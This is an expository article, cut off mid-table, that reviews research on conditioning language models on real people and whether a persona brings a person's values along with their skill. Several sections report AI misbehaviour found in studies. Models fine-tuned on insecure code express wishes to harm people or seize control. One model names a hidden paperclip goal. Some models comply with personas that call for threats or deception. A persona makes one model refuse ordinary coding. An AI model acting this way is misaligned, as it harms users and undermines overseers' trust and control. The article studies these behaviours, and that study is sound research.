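# What conditioning AI models on real people does to their competence and goals

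## What does it mean to condition a model on a real person?

Language models generate text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next, based on the text they have received so far. A user can change these predictions by supplying more information, which researchers call conditioning. Researchers have conditioned models on information about historical scientists and rulers, writers of social media posts and survey participants, sometimes to imitate these people and sometimes in the hope of better answers. Whether the model then performs tasks as well as the person could is a separate question from whether its output also reflects what the person wanted and valued.

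Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a scientist should patent a discovery that could make her rich. If the prompt names no one, the chatbot will probably answer as a helpful assistant and list considerations on both sides. If the user first writes "You are Marie Curie", it will probably answer in the first person and argue against patenting, since Curie and her husband took out no patent on their process for isolating radium. If the user instead writes "Predict what Marie Curie would say", it will probably reach the same conclusion but present it as a report about her. Only the input differs across the three cases; the model uses the same weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how it turns input into predictions.

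### Prediction and the inferred writer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program produces a passage by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

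A base model has had only this training in prediction, usually on a vast collection of human writing. It continues text, so given only the patent question, it may produce an answer, a list of similar exam questions or the rest of a newspaper interview, because such a question could come before any of these in its training data. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights to make the Assistant's turns more helpful and accurate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats the Assistant as one of the many characters that a model learns to simulate.

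Models' internal activity provides some evidence for this. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the internal activity for each. The default Assistant lay close to one extreme of the main direction along which the roles differed. They repeated the analysis on the base version of one model and found nearly the same directions. An instruction such as "You are Marie Curie" therefore has to move an assistant away from a default that post-training has built up and that a base model lacks.

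A program that predicts words learns about people because different people continue the same text differently. Marks and colleagues give the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a model can continue accurately only if it has, in some form, a model of Obama. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an earlier and much simpler demonstration. Andreas generated 10,000 encyclopedia articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Each article had one of three kinds of author: some believed one set of statements, some believed another set, and some believed everything in both. No article was labeled with its author, but the network learned to infer the kind of author because this improved its predictions. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author for 98% of new articles from the network's internal state at the fifth token. This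 inference also controlled what the network wrote. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for one kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

Real authors are harder to tell apart than three sets of beliefs, but leading models can now identify a human or AI author from a single text, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula. Let c be the text so far, u the next utterance, and z the hidden state of the speaker, including beliefs, emotions and goals. Then

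p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

The prediction is an average over all the speakers who might be talking, weighted by how well each one fits the text so far. Conditioning on a person means concentrating p(z | c) on that person. A short description does this poorly because it fits many people, as "a physicist born in Warsaw" does. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same few traits can drift into two different people without either run being wrong. A famous name narrows the possibilities much further if the training data contain enough about that person. For anyone else, the model needs more material, such as a long life story or samples of the person's conversation.

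Even then the model may not settle on one speaker. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions. A chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object has usually not chosen one. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Similarly, when a prompt only partly specifies a person, regenerating the reply may produce a different person who also fits the prompt.

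### Five ways of conditioning on a person

Information about a writer can first enter a model during pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the address of the source website before each training document. Their example is text about Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, which may be a joke on one site and a biography on another. The model had to predict only the document, not the address, and the researchers left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. An author's name could replace the address. Such labels shape the weights from the start, as the model learns which kind of text goes with which label. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels can impair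 a model's ability to infer the hidden character of a source from a short text.

Putting a person's name in the prompt is the easiest method. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it relies entirely on what the model has already learned about the name. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues used the wording "If you were a {persona}", filling in the name of a role, in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023). A phrase this short can't teach the model a subject like physics, so any improvement it produces is elicitation, which means getting the model to show an ability it already had.

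Users can also put biographical facts or writing samples into the input, with or without a name. This is in-context learning, in which the examples change the model's behaviour but not its weights. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, supplied up to 32 first-person questions and answers about a historical figure's life without giving the name. Such facts can be enough for the model to identify itself as the figure. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), models given 32 facts about a harmless figure identified as that figure 97% of the time. A problem with writing samples is that a model can match their style by copying. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, found that simply instructing a model to imitate a sample earned high style scores largely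 because the output reused the sample's wording.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ideally these are the person's own words, but for many people too few survive in a suitable form. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned on 300 questions and answers per figure, with the answers written by another language model that was instructed to embody the figure. A model trained this way to imitate Darwin learns from another imitation of him, so it may pick up the other model's version of him along with whatever is authentic.

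Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Tran and colleagues take a passage in an author's style, y⁺, and have the model rewrite it with one aspect of the style reversed, for instance making figurative language literal, to give y⁻. Subtracting the average activations for y⁻ at a layer from those for y⁺ gives a direction, s = h(y⁺) − h(y⁻). During generation they add a multiple of this direction to the activations, h′ = h + αs, where α sets the strength. They combine several directions, one for each aspect of style, and don't change the model's weights.

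Steering seems to work better for personality traits than for specific people. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on a small, 8-billion-parameter model and used another model to score the results from 0 to 100. For personality traits, the two methods scored about the same, with 90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompting. For public figures, including Marie Curie and Alan Turing, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a trait but is poor at supplying facts about a person's life. Steering also made the text much less coherent for traits and public figures alike, which may explain some of the gap.

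*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) relates steering to the use of examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a speaker z given the text c is proportional to the speaker's prior probability, p(z), multiplied by the probability of the text given that speaker, p(c | z). Facts about Curie in the input are evidence, so they affect p(c | z). Steering affects p(z), making a kind of speaker more probable before there is any evidence.

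### Writing as someone, playing someone, forecasting someone

A model can be conditioned on the same person in three ways. In author framing, the model continues an input that looks like a document by that person, such as a title page with Curie's name and a date. In role framing, the user tells an assistant to be Curie and then talks to it in that role. In forecasting, the model describes in the third person what Curie would do or say.

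The difference matters most where the person was wrong. Early workers with radium badly underestimated its dangers. A faithful continuation of Curie's laboratory notes on handling radium should reproduce that mistake, and so should a faithful performance of her. A forecaster can report the advice she would have given and add that nobody should follow it. Forecasting therefore lets the model use knowledge that the person lacked, while in the other two framings using it would be a flaw in the imitation.

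In practice, prompts often blend the framings. Researchers who build digital twins, models set up to answer or decide as one particular person would, commonly start from an assistant. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which instructs the assistant to answer a survey question "as if you are the person described" in a profile of past responses. Another, in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), combines the role and forecast framings by describing the assistant as simulating a participant and then instructing it to predict how that participant will rate a message.

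Whether the wording changes the result seems to depend on the task. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared "You are", "Think of" and an interview format on five models. The first two gave similar results. The interview, which presents the persona's details as answers to earlier questions, did better. With explicit descriptions of the persona, it reduced the best model's distance from real survey answers from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), switching from "Imagine you are a person who" to "Consider a person who" did make a difference, and models rated distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair. The first paper tested demographic groups and the second tested people in described situations, so the effect on a named individual could be larger or smaller.

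### Competence and goals

Competence is easier to measure than goals. Researchers give the model tasks with known answers and count the successes. For example, Salewski and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, treated the option the model rated most probable as its answer, and compared accuracy across personas.

The score measures how well the model performs as conditioned, which may be well below its best. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, explains that a good predictor of text must be able to predict poor chess players and confused students as well as experts, so the skill on display is "bounded above but not below by the model's power". Conditioning on a name can reduce a model's performance or bring out ability it doesn't use by default, but it can't raise performance beyond the model's limit.

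Goals are harder to measure because there is no answer key, so researchers have to infer them from choices. Salewski and colleagues did this for a simple disposition, a stable tendency to choose in a certain way. The model repeatedly chose between two options with unknown rewards while playing people of different ages. From these choices alone, the researchers estimated how much it exploited the option that had given the best rewards and how much it explored the uncertain one. Between the ages of 2 and 20, older personas explored less and exploited more.

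Andreas describes goals using a standard scheme from philosophy. An agent has beliefs about the current state of the world, and desires that rank possible future states. It forms intentions from these beliefs and desires, and the intentions produce actions. On this account, a desire is whatever systematically affects what the agent does, given its beliefs, so producing a sentence that begins "I want" isn't enough to show that an agent has one.

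A model conditioned on Curie may state the goal of isolating radium because Curie would have said so, but we can't predict anything about the model's conduct from that statement alone. A played goal belongs to the character and shapes what she does in the scene, such as planning experiments, arguing for funds and turning down distractions. It may vanish when the scene ends. Janus stresses that the network need not share its characters' goals, since it would just as readily simulate someone with the opposite aims. A goal that guides action affects what the model does across situations, including ones where nothing in the input calls for that goal.

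A similar gap exists for beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found that models speaking as historical figures asserted outdated science while the internal signals that separate true statements from false ones changed little. This result concerns beliefs rather than goals, but it is a reason not to infer a persona's inner state from what it says.

Goals that a model is only playing can still do harm. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no goals of its own, but concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the model can send email or use other tools. If a character's ambition determines which messages the model sends, that ambition guides the model's actions for as long as the role lasts. To find out whether the ambition outlasts the role, a researcher would have to change the setting. They could give the model a laboratory budget to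 manage without mentioning radium or Curie, attach a penalty to favouring radium research, and see how the model allocates the money.

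## Why might a name bring ability and values together?

A researcher who ran that budget experiment would have some reason to expect the model to show Curie's ambitions as well as her skill in chemistry. A model that learns to predict people's writing also learns which abilities tend to go with which values, because every writer has both. Prompting it for an ability may therefore also change the values it expresses.

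This matters because researchers have proposed getting useful work out of a predictor by choosing whom it predicts. For example, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers having a model predict the AI safety research that the paper's authors would do in the future. If skill and aims can't be separated, anyone who tries this will get the predicted person's aims along with their skill.

### Prediction as a mixture of authors

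With a sum over separate authors in place of the integral, the formula of Kang and colleagues becomes

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(x | z, c) p(z | c).

Here c is the input, including any name or description, and x is a possible continuation. Each z is one possible author with a complete set of traits: what she knows, how well she reasons, what she wants and how she phrases things. The term p(z | c) is the probability that this author is writing, given the input, and p(x | z, c) is the probability that she would continue with x.

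A description of the author changes p(z | c) only by moving probability from some whole authors to others. Andreas builds this into the first step of his account of how text is produced, which draws an agent's beliefs B and desires D together from a population, (B, D) ~ p_agent. Evidence about an author's beliefs is also evidence about her desires only if the two are correlated in the population, as they presumably are among real people, and the same reasoning applies to skill.

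The idea that models infer a hidden cause behind their input predates its application to people. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved for a simplified kind of training data that a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt by inferring the concept they share. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* extends this to values. The researchers gave models nonsensical two-choice questions, already answered as a particular persona would answer them. Although the questions had nothing to do with safety, the models inferred something about the persona from the answers and used it to answer later questions about safety.

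A change in an author's goals can look like a gain in ability. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers online are wrong. With a standard prompt, early language models answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had deliberated carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts supplied facts that would help with the questions.

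### A population of 1,000 authors

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 authors, with one document from each. The numbers are invented.

| | Ambitious | Unambitious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Others | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

With no further information, the chance that an author is ambitious is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. A prompt that asks for an expert restricts the model to the first row, where 50 of the 100 authors are ambitious. This raises the chance to 50%, although the prompt didn't mention ambition.

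The user could ask for someone "expert and unambitious" instead, which removes the ambition but leaves only 50 authors to learn from. Asking only for an unambitious author makes expertise less likely, because 50 of the 800 unambitious authors (6.25%) are experts, compared with 10% of the whole population.

Real models may lose less than this because a neural network can also learn from authors who match only part of the prompt. It can learn chemistry from all 100 experts and modesty from all 800 unambitious authors, and it may be able to combine the two.

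Models learn from documents, and some people write more than others. If 50 of 100 experts are ambitious, and each publishes three documents for every one by an unambitious expert, ambitious experts write 75% of the expert documents. It also matters whether the model averages over authors. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes an alternative in which the model selects the single most probable hypothesis. If 51 of the 100 experts were ambitious and all published equally, an averaging model would write as an ambitious expert about half the time, while a model that selected the more probable type would do so every time.

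A proper name fixes more traits than a description does. The word "expert" fixes one trait and leaves the others at whatever is typical of experts. "Marie Curie" picks out a single author with all her traits, including her persistence, her refusal to patent and her mistakes about the dangers of radium. This can help the user. If the named person is one of the 50 unambitious experts, the name brings less ambition than the word "expert" would. But the user also gets all of the person's other traits, including some the user may not know about.

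### How closely models tie traits together

Models infer traits they haven't been told about. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models a person's 20 answers to a personality questionnaire and had them predict that person's answers to nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. They did this for 816 people and compared the correlations between traits in the predictions with those in the real answers. The patterns matched closely, but every model exaggerated the correlations. For Gemini 2.5 the slope was 1.42, so a real correlation of 0.30 became roughly 0.43. Some of this may be a correction, because random error in people's answers weakens the real correlations, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models filter this error out. None of the questionnaires measured expertise or ambition. If the exaggeration extends to those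 traits, a model would make experts seem more ambitious than they are.

Models' activations contain similar ties. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" were similar, probably because writers often describe anxious people as inattentive. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the trait directions to be perpendicular reduced such overlaps but made steering much less effective.

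Competence and kindness may be easier to separate. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared one small model's internal directions for 385 traits with volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Traits that went together in the ratings tended to go together in the model, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two patterns. Two dimensions accounted for 59% of the variation among the model's trait directions. The traits that weighed most heavily on the first concerned intellectual competence, and those that weighed most heavily on the second concerned warmth. The model can therefore represent a brilliant, cruel character as well as a brilliant, kind one. Geng and colleagues did not test whether it uses this structure when it writes.

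*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction can keep one trait fixed while another changes. In one task, the researchers changed only a simulated user's attitude to risk and then had the model choose between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. When the prompt didn't mention colour, the choice of colour shifted with the attitude to risk. Across 477 scenarios of this kind, such shifts remained in at most 3.6% for any model when the prompt stated the user's preference on the unrelated matter. When it said the user had no preference, they remained in 38% to 76%, depending on the model. A model could correctly report that the user was indifferent, and its choice could still shift with the attitude to risk.

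By analogy, "an expert who avoids power" should work better than "an expert with no particular interest in power", though it might still reduce the model's expertise somewhat. In the same experiments, stating that a risk-seeking persona liked muted colours also made some models choose risky options less often. For one model, stating a preference on the unrelated trait reduced the main trait's effect to 82% of its original size. Ren and colleagues did not test expertise and ambition.

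### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. According to their persona selection model, post-training refines one of the many characters, real and fictional, that a model has learned to simulate. The traits of this character, the Assistant, largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way.

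Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from narrow training that has broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm people or take over the world, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained to use archaic names for birds start to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. Marks and colleagues explain both results by which traits tend to occur together. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the broad misalignment doesn't appear, because writing it is then not a sign of malice.

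Such explanations are easier to give after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained, so the same reasoning could have predicted an Assistant that was careless rather than malicious. However, the training examples contained vulnerabilities that nobody had asked for, which looks more like malice. The result with bird names is also harder to explain another way.

Chatbots also behave like characters from their training data when nobody has trained them to. In an answer about why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in stories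 of AI takeover and is unlikely to have come from the model's post-training.

Evidence from inside models suggests that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already had. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found a feature, or recurring pattern of internal activity, which grew stronger in emergently misaligned versions of the model. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and adjusting it strengthens or suppresses the misalignment. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) separately supports this, since base models in its experiments encoded emotion as clearly as their post-trained versions did.

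### Is there agency outside the persona?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas are the only source of a chatbot's goals, and one of their experiments shows why this is hard to settle. They wrote a user's message in which the user flips a coin to decide what to ask. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model showed little preference over many versions of the test. The user was the one speaking, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text in another person's voice.

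On one view, the model runs characters as an operating system runs programs, and only the characters have goals. A name would then matter a great deal, because a model playing a ruler would act on his ambition. Some of the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters, and only those traits would moderate that ambition.

The opposite view pictures the model as a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and plays characters only as far as doing so serves those goals. A character's values, whether a ruler's ambitions or a saint's kindness, would then matter less than they appear to, so having the model play a saint would offer little protection.

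Marks and colleagues also describe a possible router, a simple mechanism that selects which persona speaks. If post-training rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, the router might keep switching to whichever persona held users' attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. A user who chose Curie for her goals could still have no control over when the model stopped playing her.

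Or one persona may be acting another, which seems to describe an assistant told to be Curie. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features of a small model when it spoke as the Assistant, when it played roles such as a janitor or an English teacher, and when it wrote stories. A core of features associated with the Assistant remained in the roles but was missing from the characters in stories. If that core carries the Assistant's values, a chatbot playing a ruler may be more restrained than the same ruler in a story it writes.

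Finally, the model may follow a plot. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt without having planned to. A famous name could also supply a plot, since the story of Napoleon includes what happened to him as well as what he wanted.

Even if a persona gives a model a person's values, those values may not develop as the person's would. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a model that became a superintelligence would not arrive at the values humans would converge on, because it doesn't learn and grow as humans do.

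### How ability and values could come apart

A name may give a model a person's way of talking and little else. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that a model can play many characters without adopting a stable profile that would be recognisable on another occasion. The way someone talks can also be a poor guide to their personality. Geng and colleagues used their trait directions to infer fictional characters' personalities from dialogue, and the results contradicted human ratings for 7% of characters, who talk differently from how they are. Little John's blunt lines made him seem cold and self-interested, but the human raters saw him as a warm companion. Even when a model does take on someone's opinions, it may not hold them firmly. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models fine-tuned to play historical figures with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The larger model stood by the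 figures' outdated beliefs only 14% of the time.

Assistant training may also override a persona's values while leaving its knowledge in place. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decisions, they compared what the character did with the model's default, meaning what it did when they removed the character's personality and goals but kept the factual memories. The default was acceptable for the persona in about three quarters of cases, and the persona changed the kind of action taken in fewer than one in five. When the two differed, the default was more cautious. The characters could still describe their own traits and relationships accurately, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. This suggests that ambition is among the traits assistants reproduce least well.

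Relying on that as a safeguard would be unwise. When a persona called for force, threats, theft or deception, five of the six models complied about four times in five. Models also differ in how much a persona affects them. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a librarian persona stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had almost no effect on GPT-5.5.

Ability may not be specific to any one author. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs a procedure for multiplication, and the same procedure works for every author who multiplies correctly. A persona would then affect only whether the model uses the procedure. Similarly, a chess model could imitate a weak player while still representing the stronger move. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) offers some support for this view from models with 0.5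 to 14 billion parameters. Personas affected scores on reasoning tests most at 7 billion parameters and had an effect close to noise at 14 billion, while their effect on instruction-following remained strong. If this pattern continues in larger models, a name could change a model's conduct without improving its reasoning, and users would get the person's values without the extra ability they wanted.

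### The person on record

Anything a name brings to a model comes from the public record. A model's version of Curie draws on her papers and published letters, and on what biographers, journalists and textbook authors wrote about her. It lacks any motives she kept to herself and includes legends that others added. A model can therefore match someone's reputation closely while misrepresenting the actual person, which is one reason to measure fidelity separately.

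Much more has been recorded about famous people, and models' answers concentrate on a few of them. Goethals and Rhue (2024, *One world, one opinion?*) asked three models questions such as "Who is the greatest chemist?" in ten languages, covering 15 professions and several adjectives in 11,250 runs. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists and Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists. In every profession, one person appeared in more than two thirds of the answers. Isaac Newton was the most common mathematician in all ten languages. Political figures varied more by language. Gandhi was the most common in most languages, Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

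These results suggest that "answer as the greatest computer scientist would" may have much the same effect as naming Turing. The prompt may bring in his particular traits, even though the description seems to fit many experts. The results don't mean that models default to Turing whenever a prompt mentions a computer scientist, because a question about the greatest or most famous person makes a famous name more likely.

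Many people became famous partly because they sought recognition or power, so the people who appear most in training data may be more ambitious than equally able people whom few have heard of. Someone who wants a chemist's skill without the ambition would do better to name an excellent chemist who avoided attention than a celebrated one. However, the training data may contain so little about her that her name has no effect.

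## What happens when pretraining text is labelled with its source or author?

A little-known chemist's name may have no effect on a model partly because the model has rarely seen the name attached to her work. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers usually discard details such as a document's source, author and date before training on it. They could instead put the author's name at the start of each document. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of labelling with websites, topics and quality scores, and much less often with authors.

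### Control codes and quality tags

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 GB of text in which every passage began with a control code naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a section of Reddit. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of the text without a code. After training, a user could choose the code. Given the opening words "A knife" and the code for horror stories, the model wrote about a narrator who jumped when the knife hit. With the code for reviews, it wrote that a knife "is a tool and this one does the job well" and gave a rating of 4.0.

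A code could also add features the user hadn't asked for. When Keskar and colleagues combined the code for a dieting forum with the codes for English-German translation, the output stayed coherent over several lines. The translation data consisted of shuffled single lines, so the model had taken this coherence from the forum, along with the subject of dieting.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text by quality instead of source. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful content, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag before the sentence depending on its score. When their small model (124 million parameters) wrote after a "good" tag, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. It also predicted the last word of a passage slightly better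 than the untagged model did, whereas removing toxic documents from the training data made a model worse at this.

The tagged model had learned about language from toxic sentences without becoming toxic. Someone who wants an expert's skill without the expert's ambition hopes for the same kind of separation. But a classifier can tag toxicity because it is visible in a single sentence, and ambition may not be. The separation also worked less well for programming, where the tags marked lines that broke a style guide and the tagged model solved fewer test problems than the untagged one.

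In an experiment on leaking personal information, labels worked better when the model saw them throughout training than when it saw them only in the second half. The final scores were 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively, where lower is better.

### Training with addresses, then without them

Gao and colleagues used source labels to make training more efficient. Their method, metadata conditioning with cooldown, puts an address such as en.wikipedia.org before each document but computes the loss, the penalty for poor predictions, only over the document:

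L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | a, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

Here a is the address and each xᵢ is a token of the document. Leaving the address out of the sum is called loss masking. In preliminary trials, the model did slightly worse when it was also trained to predict the address.

The cooldown, which is the final 10% of training, leaves out the addresses, and this makes a large difference. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning when tested without them. A model trained without any labels averaged 55.7%, and one trained with the cooldown averaged 56.7%.

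These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels cut the data needed by 33%. Gao and colleagues found gains at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although they trained each model only once.

Addresses still steer the labelled model after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues put a made-up address before each test's questions, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a test of science facts. This raised the labelled model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2% and made almost no difference to the unlabelled model. Real addresses had larger effects on some tests. On commonsense questions without worked examples, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address and 60.9% with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site. With the address of 4chan, a forum notorious for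 offensive posts, it scored 53.6%. The trivia site's address must have helped the model use knowledge it already had.

When given Wikipedia's address, the model wrote text several times less toxic than that of a model trained on unlabelled text and given no address. A source label can therefore change both accuracy and toxicity, as one would expect if the model associates each source with a set of traits. However, Gao and colleagues tested accuracy with one group of addresses and toxicity with another, so their results don't show how closely the two change together for any single source.

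A label doesn't have to mean anything to make training more efficient. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, the model again averaged 56.7%, so marking which documents shared an address was enough. An author's name might help in the same way even if the model knew nothing else about the author. Many authors write only a few documents, but rare labels seem to be useful too. When the researchers kept only addresses with more than about 100 documents and marked the rest "unknown", the model lost part of the gain.

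### When labels help and when they hurt

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* uses artificial languages to show how much harm labels can do when a text is short. The researchers built each language's grammar by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels, which gives 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices, and the labelled models saw blanks instead of labels on half of their training sequences. The researchers then gave each model the start of a new, unlabelled sequence and checked whether it completed the sequence grammatically.

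| Choices revealed in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens given | 25 tokens given | 50 tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five tokens, the model trained without labels usually succeeded and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the labelled models did as well as the unlabelled one or better. After five tokens, a classifier could identify the grammar from the heavily labelled models' internal states no better than by chance, which suggests that these models did poorly because they had not yet identified the grammar. In the mixture formula, a label gives the model the source z directly, so the model gets less practice at estimating p(z | c) from the text.

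A model trained with authors' names might have a similar weakness. It could imitate Curie well when given her name but fail to recognise her from a sentence or two. That would be a drawback for anyone conditioning on short writing samples, but it could also make a few stray hints in a prompt less likely to evoke an unwanted persona.

Fan and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on the length of the prompt, this time with real text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the unlabelled model's final performance. This advantage appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples, where the labelled model averaged 47.8% and the unlabelled one 46.7%. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and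 colleagues' cooldown method and found no gain, possibly because their data, models and testing software were different. The 33% saving may not carry over to other settings.

In the same experiments, labels for quality or topic didn't speed up training. *Beyond URLs*, by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), attributes this to the labels being too coarse, with only a few levels for quality. With a quality scale about ten times finer, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion without labels. With freely worded topics instead of fixed categories, it needed 80 billion. A person's name is a very fine label, which is a reason to expect that it would also speed up training. But combining the web address with the fine quality score gave no lasting improvement over using one of them.

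Source labels can help a model tell writers apart. *Beyond URLs* tested this on 2,157 articles by 13 *Guardian* writers, training classifiers to identify the writer from a model's internal state after at most 100 tokens. At a middle layer, the classifiers did best on models trained with web addresses or fine topic labels and worst on the unlabelled model, although none of the labels named a writer. Subject matter may explain part of this, because journalists tend to specialise. At later layers the classifiers reached 100% accuracy, so the task was too easy to show how well the models distinguish people who write alike.

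Topic labels turned out to be useful for steering even when they didn't speed up training. Fan and colleagues strengthened their effect by comparing the scores that the model gives each possible next token with and without the label:

s = s(no label) + γ [s(label) − s(no label)].

Setting γ to 1 gives the model's ordinary response to the label. A larger γ exaggerates the label's effect, and the researchers mostly used 1.5. If the label were a person's name, a larger γ would exaggerate how that person's writing differs from average writing, so it might produce a caricature.

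### Earlier writing as the label

The closest test of author conditioning during pretraining seems to be *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* by Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026). In place of a name, they gave the model the author's earlier writing. Ordinary training treats two posts by the same person as if strangers had written them. Soni and colleagues joined each author's documents together, in order of time where they knew it, and trained the model to predict each word from everything the author had written before it:

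P(Wₜ | U) = ∏ᵢ P(wₜ,ᵢ | wₜ,₁ … wₜ,ᵢ₋₁, U).

Wₜ is the author's current document, wₜ,ᵢ is its i-th word and U is the author's earlier documents. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B, which was already pretrained, and trained small added components amounting to about 0.17% of its parameters. Their data consisted of blogs, tweets, reviews, books and forum posts by 117,656 anonymised authors.

They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states for eight tasks. In four, the classifier predicted a review's star rating. The others were to identify a tweet's stance on a topic, a tweet's sentiment, a blogger's occupation and a blogger's age. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, for every task except age, where it gives the correlation between predicted and true age. The control model trained on the same documents one at a time, without linking those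 by the same author.

| Task | Original model, text alone | Original model, with earlier writing | Control model, text alone | Author-trained model, with earlier writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
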